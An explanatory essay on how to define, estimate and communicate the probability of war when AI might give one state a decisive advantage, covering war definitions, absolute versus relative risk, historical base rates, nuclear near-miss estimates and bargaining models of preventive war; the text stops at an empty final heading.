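# Estimating and Communicating the Probability of War When a Technology May Give One State a Decisive Advantage

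## What a war probability is, and the two ways to state it

A war probability is an estimate of how likely certain states are to fight a war within a certain period. Governments rely on such estimates, openly or not, whenever they decide how large an army to keep or how hard to press a rival. Estimating the probability is harder when a new technology may upset the balance between states, and artificial intelligence is now the leading case. Some analysts think that the first state to build a sufficiently capable system could dominate all the others. Its rivals might then fight to stop it, or the leader might fight to keep them from catching up.

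*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, might tempt states into war. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war, one fought now for fear of being weaker later, to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one.

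The claim that war is unlikely is about absolute probability. The claim about monopolies compares two probabilities, and it would be equally true if they were 4% and 1% or 0.0004% and 0.0001%. Neither claim fully answers the question that opens Burdette and Demelash's abstract, whether the race for advanced AI will make war more likely. Answering it requires comparing the probability of war with the race to the probability without it, and a low probability can still be three times what it would otherwise have been. Readers also tend to remember only half of such a finding. When Clark (2025) summarised the RAND work in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, he answered the same question with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI" and left out the low absolute probability.

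### Fixing the event

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war over AI at 2%. Nobody can use the number or check it later until the analyst says which states might fight, what would count as a war, by what date, and under what conditions.

Gamblers learned this in January 2026, when American special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, in a raid that killed 75 people. The prediction market Polymarket had taken bets on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. Quartz reported that the company ruled the raid was not an invasion, because the contract covered only an offensive "intended to establish control" over some part of the country. A bettor who had staked about $30,000 on Maduro's exit made more than $400,000 from the same raid, according to Straight Arrow News' *What's an invasion?*

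Scholars of war mostly use a stricter threshold. J. David Singer and Melvin Small began the Correlates of War Project, which catalogues wars since 1816. It defines war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War* that an interstate war must have recognised states fighting on both sides, and that the 1,000 deaths are the combined total for all of those states. The requirement of sustained combat excludes one-sided violence such as massacres. Singer and Small also counted only the deaths of military personnel.

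This definition excludes some of the events that people fear in an AI race. A cyberattack that wrecks a rival's training run but kills nobody is not a war, and neither is a missile strike on a data centre that kills 200 engineers and goes unanswered. On a literal reading, even a single nuclear explosion over a city might not count if the victims were civilians and the other side did not fight back. Anyone concerned about nuclear use should therefore estimate its probability separately.

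A lower threshold includes far more conflicts. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* records cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and lists roughly 300 disputes for 1993 to 2001, or more than thirty a year. Several clashes in one dispute can also add up to a war even if none was large enough on its own, so a forecast of "the outbreak of war" may have no clear date on which it comes true.

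The threshold also depends on which states the forecast covers. For a war between two particular states, the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* requires each state to suffer at least 100 battle deaths fighting the other or to send at least 1,000 troops into battle against it. A state could therefore fight in a large war alongside an ally but fight the rival named in the forecast too little to meet this threshold.

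People probably disagree about AI and war partly because they define war differently. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence in which states answer a rival's bid for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage". Someone who expects a good deal of sabotage and someone who expects no war may both be right if the definition of war excludes sabotage.

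### Decisive advantage, and two kinds of attack

The conditions in an estimate need to be defined as carefully as the event. Most estimates about AI and war depend on a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to dominate its rivals despite their resistance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the leading state can get its way by every instrument of power and can keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will confer such an advantage, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could tolerate, which would be very hard against a nuclear power. But they add that rivals may act on their fear of such an advantage whether or not it is attainable. The chance of war may therefore be quite different under the condition "if one state gains a decisive advantage"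 than under "if its rivals believe that it soon will."

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A commenter on the same post, after looking into the question, put the chance below 10%. Both estimates assume that only one country has developed superintelligence, so neither is the overall probability that a country will gain a decisive advantage.

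Leaving out the condition on a probability can even make the less likely of two attacks look likelier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state with a monopoly on AGI would have a 5% chance of attacking to preserve it, and that a state facing a rival close to AGI would have a 2% chance of attacking to stop the rival. If there is only a 20% chance that any state ever holds a monopoly and a 90% chance that some state comes close, the overall chance is 1% for an attack to preserve a monopoly and 1.8% for an attack to prevent one.

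An attack can be preventive or pre-emptive. A state launches a *preventive attack* to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, for example by bombing a half-built data centre for fear of what an AI trained there could do in three years. It launches a *pre-emptive attack* because it believes the rival is about to strike, for example by hitting missile launchers whose crews seem to be preparing to fire. Writers often swap the terms. Delaney, for example, writes of "pre-emptive war" to keep an adversary from reaching superintelligence, which is usually called preventive. The evidence for prevention is a forecast of power years ahead, while the evidence for pre-emption is a warning about the next hours or days. AI could plausibly add to both dangers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that even unjustified worries about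 a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Neither kind of attack has to end in war, because the victim may not fight back. If the chance of a preventive attack is 3%, and one in four such attacks would lead to war, the chance of war from a preventive attack is 0.75%. The abstract of the earlier RAND version compared preventive wars. In its abstract, a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive attacks but still describes the probability of war as low.

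### Absolute and relative probability

An *absolute probability* is the chance that a defined war occurs within a stated period, such as 3% in ten years. A *relative probability* is a comparison of two chances, stated as a ratio, a difference or a ranking.

If two states have a 0.2% chance of going to war in a given year and a new technology raises it to 0.6%, the risk has tripled. The *risk ratio*, which is the probability of war under one condition divided by its probability under another, is 3. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.4 percentage points. A ranking would show only that war is more likely with the technology than without it. Even with the technology, the chance that the year passes without a war is 99.4%.

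These statements are all true, but they leave very different impressions. The ratio does not show how large either chance is, since 0.002% and 0.006% would give the same ratio. It also depends on which outcome the analyst names. The risk of war has tripled, while the chance of peace has fallen from 99.8% to 99.4%, a decline of less than half of one per cent. The difference is 0.4 percentage points for either outcome. The word "points" matters because a reader told of "a 0.4% rise" could reasonably take it to mean 0.4% of the original 0.2%, which is next to nothing. A ranking, such as Burdette and Demelash's comparison of the two motives for preventive war, does not even show how far apart the two chances are.

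### From one year to ten

Annual figures make war look remote, and policymakers usually plan for longer than a year. To find the chance over ten years, start with the chance of getting through one year without war, which at 0.6% a year is 0.994. The chance of getting through ten such years is 0.994 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.942. The chance of at least one war is what remains, about 5.8%. In general, for a yearly chance *p* and a period of *n* years,

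P(at least one war) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Adding the ten yearly chances would give 6%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts decades with war in two separate years. The error grows as the period gets longer.

| Period | Chance at 0.2% a year | Chance at 0.6% a year | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 0.4 points |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 5.8% | 2.9 | 3.9 points |
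| 100 years | 18.1% | 45.2% | 2.5 | 27.1 points |

The risk ratio shrinks as the period lengthens because no probability can exceed 100%, while the difference keeps growing over these periods. So even a risk ratio has to be stated with its period.

Historians of war often start from an *annual rate*, the expected number of wars per year, which is not quite a probability because a year can have more than one war. If the world averaged one interstate war every two years, the rate would be 0.5, but the chance of at least one war in a given year would be about 39%. If wars begin independently of one another, the chance of at least one war over a period is 1 − e^(−rate × years). For rates as low as those in the table, the two formulas give almost identical answers.

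Both formulas as written assume that the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful in a technology race. Eight years at 0.2% and two at 2% produce a ten-year chance of 5.5%, close to the 5.8% from a steady 0.6% a year. A government would want to know which case it faced, because in the uneven one most of the risk falls in two years that it might prepare for.

Rendall and colleagues write that nuclear deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run, a common remark that relies on the same assumption. If the yearly risk is constant, this is correct, though the run may be very long. At 0.6% a year, the cumulative chance of war takes about 115 years to reach one half and about 765 years to reach 99%. If the yearly risk instead started at 0.6% and halved every twenty years, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 16%.

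### What the number can mean for an event that happens once

The probability of a particular war is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects the war given what they know. It can't be measured as a frequency, because the next decade will happen only once. Someone who puts the probability at 2% should have no preference between winning a prize if the war happens and winning the same prize if they draw the one black ball from an urn of fifty balls.

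Beliefs of this kind can differ widely among people who have seen the same evidence. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), a book on how officials handle uncertainty, recounts how Barack Obama asked advisers in 2011 how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams whose job was to be sceptical went as low as 30 or 40%. Obama complained that the discussion had left him more confused. Bin Laden either lived there or did not, so the estimates differed because the advisers interpreted the evidence differently.

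He was there, but that single outcome favours the 95% answer over the 60% answer by odds of only about 1.6 to 1. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge, since ten years of peace would hardly distinguish a forecaster who had said 2% from one who had said 6%. People can test *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 5% of the events that a forecaster gives a 5% chance should occur. A good record on many other questions is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to listen to the same person about a war that has no close precedent.

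Degrees of belief also have to be consistent with one another. An analyst who gives 1% to an American–Chinese war over AI this decade, and 0.5% to an American–Chinese war this decade from any cause, has made a mistake whatever the evidence, because the second probability includes the first.

Some officials would rather not use such numbers. James Mattis, the former US defence secretary, held that nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of a military action. Friedman replies that if nobody can judge a policy's results, nobody can say that it has a better chance than the alternative. Anyone who supports a policy must also believe that its odds are good enough to make the policy worthwhile. Friedman's argument counters the extreme view, but it is compatible with the more modest view that it is sometimes easier to compare probabilities than to estimate them. An analyst might have good grounds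 to think that dispersed, hardened data centres make an attack less tempting, but very little idea how likely the attack was to begin with.

### Which decisions need which figure

For some decisions the comparison is enough. If a government can build the same computing capacity in a few large sites or in many dispersed ones, at the same cost and with the same benefits, it only needs to know which plan makes war less likely.

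If dispersal costs more, the ranking is no longer enough to choose between the options. Suppose dispersal would halve the yearly chance of a war that the government values as a loss of $10 trillion. If that chance is 0.6%, halving it removes 0.3 percentage points of risk, worth an average of $30 billion a year, but if it is 0.02%, halving it removes only 0.01 points, worth $1 billion a year. An official who knows only that dispersal "halves the risk" cannot tell whether to pay $5 billion a year for it.

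Deciding whether to accept a risk at all also requires an absolute figure, including for a state considering an attack. In one of Patell and Guest's models, a state watches a rival approach a decisive advantage. The rival has signalled restraint but will turn aggressive with probability *p* once it has the power. The worried state would lose *c* by fighting now and *V* by falling victim to the stronger rival later. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of *p* × *V*, so the state holds back only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If the loss from war is a quarter of the loss from domination, the threshold is 25%. Doubling *p* from 15% to 30% would then give the worried state a reason to attack, while doubling it from 5% to 10% would not.

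## Estimating the baseline from the record of past wars

To make an absolute estimate, an analyst usually starts by picking a *reference class*, the set of past cases that seem most like the one in question. The analyst then counts the wars in it and divides by the number of years it covers. The result is a *baseline*, the probability of war before adding any effect of the new technology. Most disagreements about baselines are about which wars and years to count.

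### What the lists of wars contain

Most counts of wars between states start from the list kept by the Correlates of War Project, which has a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. The list stops in 2007, so anyone counting up to the present has to add later wars by hand, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses the 95 wars on the list that began between 1823 and 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, so the chance that at least one begins somewhere in a given year is about 41%.

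The list's death tolls and coverage are both open to question. Ten of the wars have recorded death tolls of exactly 1,000 or 1,001, according to peacesciencer's *cow_war_inter*, a version of the list for statistical software. Someone may have decided that the fighting was a war and found a number afterwards. *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (Reiter 2020) describes a rival list that Reiter and two colleagues built with a threshold of 500 deaths. They found several wars that the standard list misses, including fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s and between France and Tunisia in 1961.

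Most of these wars are weak evidence about a war over advanced AI, which would probably involve great powers. There is no official list of great powers, but if Japan counts as one by 1904 and China by 1950, great powers have fought on opposite sides in ten wars since 1816: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866, the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War, the First World War, two Soviet–Japanese border wars in 1938 and 1939, the Second World War and the Korean War. That averages one every 21 years, but all ten began between 1853 and 1950.

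### When the count is zero

No two great powers have fought a direct war in the 73 years since the Korean armistice of 1953. The yearly chance of such a war must still be above zero, even though dividing zero wars by 73 years gives zero. If the chance were 0.5% a year, 73 peaceful years in a row would happen about 69% of the time.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this in the eighteenth century. Suppose that an analyst who has not yet looked at the record considers every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. After *n* years, of which *s* saw a war begin, the chance for the following year is

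(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no wars in 73 years, the estimated chance of war in the next year is 1/75, or 1.3%. This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. The chance of at least one war in the next ten years is 10/84, or about 12%. Each further year of peace lowers the one-year estimate slightly, to 1/76 and then 1/77.

Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half when there is no record, which is an awkward starting point. An analyst who applied it in 1953 would have put the chance of a new great-power war within a year at 50%. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting assumption, which puts more weight on chances close to 0 and 100%. This amounts to adding half a year of war and half a year of peace to the record, which lowers the estimate to 0.5/74, or 0.7%. From the same evidence, the two rules give estimates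 that differ by a factor of two because their starting assumptions differ.

An analyst can also estimate the highest yearly chance of war that is reasonably consistent with the record. If the yearly chance is *p*, the probability of 73 peaceful years is (1 − *p*)⁷³, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/73, or 4%. Statisticians use this value of *p* as a 95% upper bound. A 4% yearly chance gives about a one-in-three chance of war over a decade, so 73 years of peace are too few to rule out a risk that most governments would find alarming.

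The estimates also change with the starting date and with the treatment of two doubtful cases.

| Period counted | Years in which a great-power war began | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–2026 | 0 of 73 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 4% |
| 1953–2026, with the 1969 clashes as a war | 1 of 73 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 6% |
| 1945–2026, without Korea | 0 of 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 1945–2026, with Korea | 1 of 81 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 6% |
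| 1945–2026, with Korea and 1969 | 2 of 81 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 8% |
| 1816–2026, with Korea | 9 of 210 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 7% |

(The ten wars since 1816 began in nine separate years, because two began in 1939.)

American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years. Whether that was a great-power war depends on whether China, whose communist government had taken power only in 1949, counted as a great power. Reiter and his colleagues also count the Soviet Union as a participant, which would make it a war between the two superpowers even if China was not a great power.

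In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought over an island in the Ussuri River. Both countries already had nuclear weapons. The death toll is disputed, but most estimates are well below 1,000, so the clashes do not meet the usual threshold for a war. An analyst who wants to know how often nuclear-armed great powers shoot at each other might count them anyway, which would double Laplace's estimate. In the count from 1816, adding or removing one war changes the estimate by only about half a percentage point.

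Starting in 1953 also makes war look less frequent, because the period begins just as the last war between great powers ended. The long count mostly avoids this problem, but it includes more than a century in which nobody had nuclear weapons. An analyst could instead count wars between nuclear-armed states, whether or not they are great powers. That count includes at least one war, which India and Pakistan fought in 1999, the year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

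### Whether war has declined

If the world has become more peaceful, the wars of the nineteenth century should count for less in the baseline. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that it has in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). As Reiter summarises it, Pinker argues that violence of all kinds, from murder to war between states, has fallen over the centuries, for reasons ranging from international peacekeeping to better personal hygiene. Reiter is sympathetic to part of this explanation, and thinks that democracy, trade and international organisations restrain states and could continue to do so.

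Part of the dispute is over whether to scale old death tolls to the size of the world's population, as Pinker does. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, object that this inflates the tolls of ancient wars and so creates an apparent decline. In their data, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed about 13 million people, though they warn that the true figure could be a tenth of that. Scaled to the 2015 population, those 13 million deaths become roughly 390 million, compared with about 230 million for the Second World War on the same scale. The adjustment makes sense for estimating an average person's chance of dying in a war, but it has no bearing on how often wars start.

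When scholars divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight, the result depends on how many states exist. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so if the number of states doubles while wars stay equally common, the risk per pair falls to about a quarter. Clauset considers this a poor test of whether war has declined, since pairs of states do not generate wars independently or with equal probability. For the same reason, the average pair is a bad guide to the risk of war between the United States and China.

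Cirillo and Taleb's data cover 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people between AD 1 and 2015, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictators. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. Several decades without such a conflict are therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. For the years since 1500, which have better records, they found that the timing of large conflicts was consistent with random arrival at a constant rate. Because their data mix massacres and rebellions with wars between states, this result is only indirect evidence about wars between great powers.

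Clauset's test is more relevant because it uses only interstate wars. He called a war "large" if it was in the deadliest quarter, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the real starting dates, gave each war a death toll drawn at random from the real ones, and repeated this many times. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. He also found that the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance by the usual statistical standard. Even if no large wars began after 2003, this would take only a few decades less.

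The 62% refers to a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. Pinker's supporters could fairly ask about the stretch after 1940, since nuclear weapons and the United Nations both date from the start of it. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the whole period, five or fewer would have landed in the last 64 years about 10% of the time. This suggests that the risk fell after 1940, but is well short of proof. Clauset accepts that the underlying risk may have changed, but thinks that the change cannot have been dramatic. However, a halving of the rate would fit his data at least as well as no change, and would make a big difference to anyone using the baseline.

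Reiter pointed out in 2020 that there had been no war between states in the 17 years since 2003, with the arguable exception of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. If a new war starts every 1.91 years on average, the chance that any particular gap lasts at least 17 years is about 1 in 7,000. But a long gap is more likely to appear somewhere in two centuries than at any particular time, and Clauset's data already contain one of 18 years. Two such gaps would be surprising if the rate were constant, though they may only mean that wars come in clusters. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has since ended the more recent gap.

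The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached the most pessimistic conclusions, though he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had wanted Pinker to be right. In *Only the Dead* (2019) he looked for a decline in three senses and found one in only one of them, and only at the end of the Cold War. According to a passage from the book quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half. This measure includes uses of force that never became wars, and the number of states grew enormously over the same period, so the rise does not show that individual states became more aggressive.

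Braumoeller was more worried about how far wars escalate. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimates that a conflict that passes 1,000 battle deaths has about a 50% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the Iraq war of 1990, and a 2% chance of becoming as devastating as the First World War. He found no sign that these odds have improved. If states keep fighting 50 wars a century, he puts the chance of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of humanity at about 13% per century, which is roughly 0.14% a year. He thinks leaders escalate wars this far because they do not want to lose, and each step looks reasonable at the time.

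None of this settles which period to count. Someone persuaded by Pinker would put the baseline for great-power war at around 1% a year or less, while one persuaded by Braumoeller might prefer the 4 or 5% a year from the long count. The statistical tests are too weak to exclude either figure, so the baseline should probably be a range that covers both.

### Estimates from near misses

Counting wars leaves out the occasions when one nearly happened. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras 2021) collects attempts to improve on such counts for nuclear war. In one chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. We can infer little about the chance of heads from sixty-six tails in a row. But if the coin teetered on its edge in one of those tosses, as he thinks it did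 in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, that is a reason to think that the chance is not tiny.

Hellman's method comes from engineers who study nuclear power plants. They split a disaster that has never happened into a chain of smaller failures, some of which have. His first attempt considered only crises over Cuba, and *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) lists the numbers he used:

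- An event that could set off a crisis occurs with a rate of 6% a year. As Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, explains, he counted three such events in fifty years.
- Such an event leads to a major crisis 33% of the time.
- A major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon 10 to 50% of the time.

Multiplying these together gives a 0.2 to 1% chance of nuclear use per year. Hellman estimated the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 0.02 to 0.5% per year, which implies a 10 to 50% chance that nuclear use would escalate to full-scale war.

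In the Johns Hopkins volume he drops most of the chain and brackets the risk between a value he considers too high and one he considers too low. A risk of 10% a year is too high, he argues, because the world would then have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through 66 years without a nuclear war. A risk of 0.1% a year is too low because a thousand years would include roughly fifteen crises like the Cuban one, and at least one would probably end in nuclear war. He settles on about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%.

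The argument against 0.1% depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of nuclear war at no more than one in a hundred. If such a crisis occurs once every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8%, and Bundy's imply at most 0.015%. Both men took part in the deliberations during the crisis, and Scouras thinks one could argue for either figure even with the evidence available now.

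Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled the narrower risk that the United States or Russia would launch missiles after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to such a launch. Some of the inputs came from American records for 1977 to 1983, when the warning systems produced between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year. Running the model 10,000 times with different inputs gave a median risk of 0.9% a year and a mean of 2%. The 90% interval ran from 0.02% to 7%, a roughly 350-fold range. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

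For the final steps in their tree, which have never happened, Barrett and colleagues assumed in advance that every probability was equally likely, as Laplace's rule does. Oddly, this means that fewer false alarms in the record raise the model's estimate of how dangerous each alarm is, because officials have dismissed fewer of them in the past. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and overall trends than to particular values.

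A deeper objection to using near misses at all is that the same incident can be evidence of danger or of working safeguards. In October 1962, American ships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests that the chance of a launch was around 25%, since one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. But Scouras notes that Soviet procedure required the consent of three officers. The incident may show that one man's temperament averted a nuclear explosion, or that a safeguard worked. A long list of false alarms is ambiguous in the same way, because officials caught every one.

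The list is also incomplete. Andrew Bennett, who wrote the volume's chapter on historical cases, warns that secrecy biases any list of close calls, though he thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk. A fuller list could do this only if the incidents on it had some real chance of escalating.

The near agreement between Hellman's 1% and Laplace's 1.3% gives little reason for more confidence in either, because they are estimates of different events. A great-power war might stay conventional, and a launch after a false alarm might end before any sustained combat. Both figures also rely on the same decades without a catastrophe, so they are not independent evidence.

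Hellman does not think the risk is constant either. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he likened the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during it to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a rise from about 1% a year to about 17%. This increase reflects his judgement about one war, and he could not have derived it by counting past events.

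### What no past case contains

All of these counts come from periods when either nobody had nuclear weapons or the leading powers could expect nuclear retaliation. AI might end nuclear deterrence, for example by allowing one state to find and destroy a rival's missiles before they could be launched, and no past case includes a technology that did so.

The 73 years since 1953 are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. If deterrence kept the peace, we can learn little from them about what would happen without it. The 129 years before 1945 were far more violent, with great-power wars beginning in eight of them, or about 6% a year. Those years had no nuclear deterrence, but they are not a close match either. Unlike any government in 1866 or 1914, a government that expects to lose its deterrent still has its nuclear weapons and may think about using them while it can.

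An analyst can still start from a baseline of 1 or 2% a year, as long as everyone understands that it describes the world before the new technology and needs adjusting. The analyst cannot estimate the adjustment from the count of past wars. Estimating it requires a reason to think that an expected loss of power makes states fight, and some measure of how much past power shifts and attacks on nuclear programmes raised the risk of war.

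## Why an expected shift in power can cause war

An expected loss of power gives a state a reason to fight now rather than later, but it does not explain why the state fights at all when it could use its present strength to demand a good deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out this puzzle in the form that much later work has used.

### Why war is a puzzle

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth $100 billion to each of them. The first has a 60% chance of winning it in a war, and the war would cost each side $20 billion. Fighting is worth an average of $40 billion to the first state and $20 billion to the second. Any division that gives the first state between $40 billion and $80 billion of the territory would leave both better off than a war. This range is as wide as the combined cost of fighting. If the first state's chance of winning rose to 80%, the range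 would shift to between $60 billion and $100 billion but would not disappear, so a state's expectation of winning cannot explain why it went to war.

Some wars happen because leaders misjudge the costs, or because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses. Fearon thinks both explanations matter in practice, but he wanted to know whether rational leaders acting for the state as a whole would ever fight. A probability of war based on his theory therefore leaves out wars that begin for either of the first two reasons.

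His first answer is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to hide or misrepresent them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to well over 100%, which left little room for a deal. Japan could have corrected the Russians only by revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder.

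Fearon's second answer is the *commitment problem*: a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. In 1914 German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans against Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid being attacked while it was still relatively weak. But once Russia was stronger, it would have had no reason to hold back, because Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. A declining state in this position fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion.

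Fearon does not think this logic alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and the fear of decline made them more willing to risk that it would not. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, went much further and wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If Taylor was even half right, a baseline drawn from those wars already includes much of the effect of power shifts, and an analyst who adds the effect of a new technology may count some of that effect twice.

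Fearon also considered whether wars happen because states cannot divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. Instead of fighting for the whole prize, two states could draw lots, with each state's odds the same as in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

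Powell also doubts that private information explains some important wars. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became more confident that no concession they could accept would satisfy Hitler, and they fought. If uncertainty about his aims had caused the war, Britain should have become more willing to make a deal as it learned more about them. Delaney expects both mechanisms to operate in a race to superintelligence, but worries more about the commitment problem.

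### How large the shift must be

A rising state that wants to avoid war can offer the declining state everything in dispute today, but it can credibly promise for the future only what it could not take back by force. If this offer and this promise are together worth less than what the declining state could win by fighting now, the declining state attacks. Powell shows that this happens when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the gains from keeping the peace.

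The condition is simplest when both states care about the future almost as much as the present. If war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything in dispute, a one-off shift of Δ in the chance of winning leads to war when

Δ > *d* / (1 − *d*)

A war that destroyed 10% of the benefits would require a shift of more than 11 percentage points, and one that destroyed a third would require more than 50 points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. This is a good reason to expect peace between states that can devastate each other, unless one of them believes it can attack without suffering much retaliation.

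Powell applies the same reasoning to pre-emptive attacks. Suppose that either state would have a 60% chance of winning if it struck first and a 40% chance if it struck second. If one state keeps negotiating, its rival can gain 20 points by striking first. When war would destroy 10% of the benefits, a shift of 11 points is enough to make fighting worthwhile. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way, since even in July 1914 they did not think that one side would attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, by narrowing the range of deals that would hold.

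*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) finds that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. Such shifts might look safe under Powell's condition because it compares one period with the next. Suppose that war would destroy 10% of the benefits and that a state's chance of winning falls by two percentage points a year for ten years. No single year's loss comes near the 11 points needed to meet Powell's condition, but the total is 20. In the first year, the rising state cannot credibly promise to give up what it will be able to take in the tenth, so if both states are patient enough, the declining one will fight at some point during the decline. An analyst who considers only sudden breakthroughs in AI could therefore miss the risk from a lead that widens steadily.

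### A worked example

In a simplified version of Fearon's model, two states dispute something worth 1 per period forever. Both have a *discount factor* of 0.9, meaning that they value anything they will receive next period at 0.9 times its value today. An income of 1 per period is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now, and a lower chance, *w*, from the next period onwards. The winner keeps the whole stake for good. War also costs the declining state *c* in every period, measured as a share of the stake. Fighting now is therefore worth

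10 × (0.6 − *c*) = 6 − 10*c*

If the state waits, the most that its rival can offer today is the whole stake, worth 1. From the next period onwards, the rival has no reason to offer more than the declining state could win by fighting then, which is *w* − *c* per period. If that is negative, the declining state gets nothing, since it can always choose not to fight. All the later periods together are worth 9 times as much as a single period today, so waiting is worth

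1 + 9 × (*w* − *c*), or just 1 if *c* is greater than *w*

Suppose first that the state's chance of winning will fall only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.55. Waiting is worth 5.95 − 9*c* and fighting now is worth 6 − 10*c*, so the state fights only if *c* is below 0.05. By waiting, it gets the whole stake today instead of 0.6 of it and avoids one period of the costs of war, a gain of 0.4 + *c*. But it loses 0.05 in every later period, which is worth 0.45 today.

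If the chance will instead fall to 0.3, waiting is worth 3.7 − 9*c* at any cost up to 0.3, which is less than the 6 − 10*c* that fighting now is worth. Above 0.3, a later war would not be worth fighting, so waiting is worth only 1, and fighting now is better as long as 6 − 10*c* is more than 1. Fighting now is therefore better at any cost below 0.5, which is ten times the threshold for the smaller fall.

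### From thresholds to probabilities

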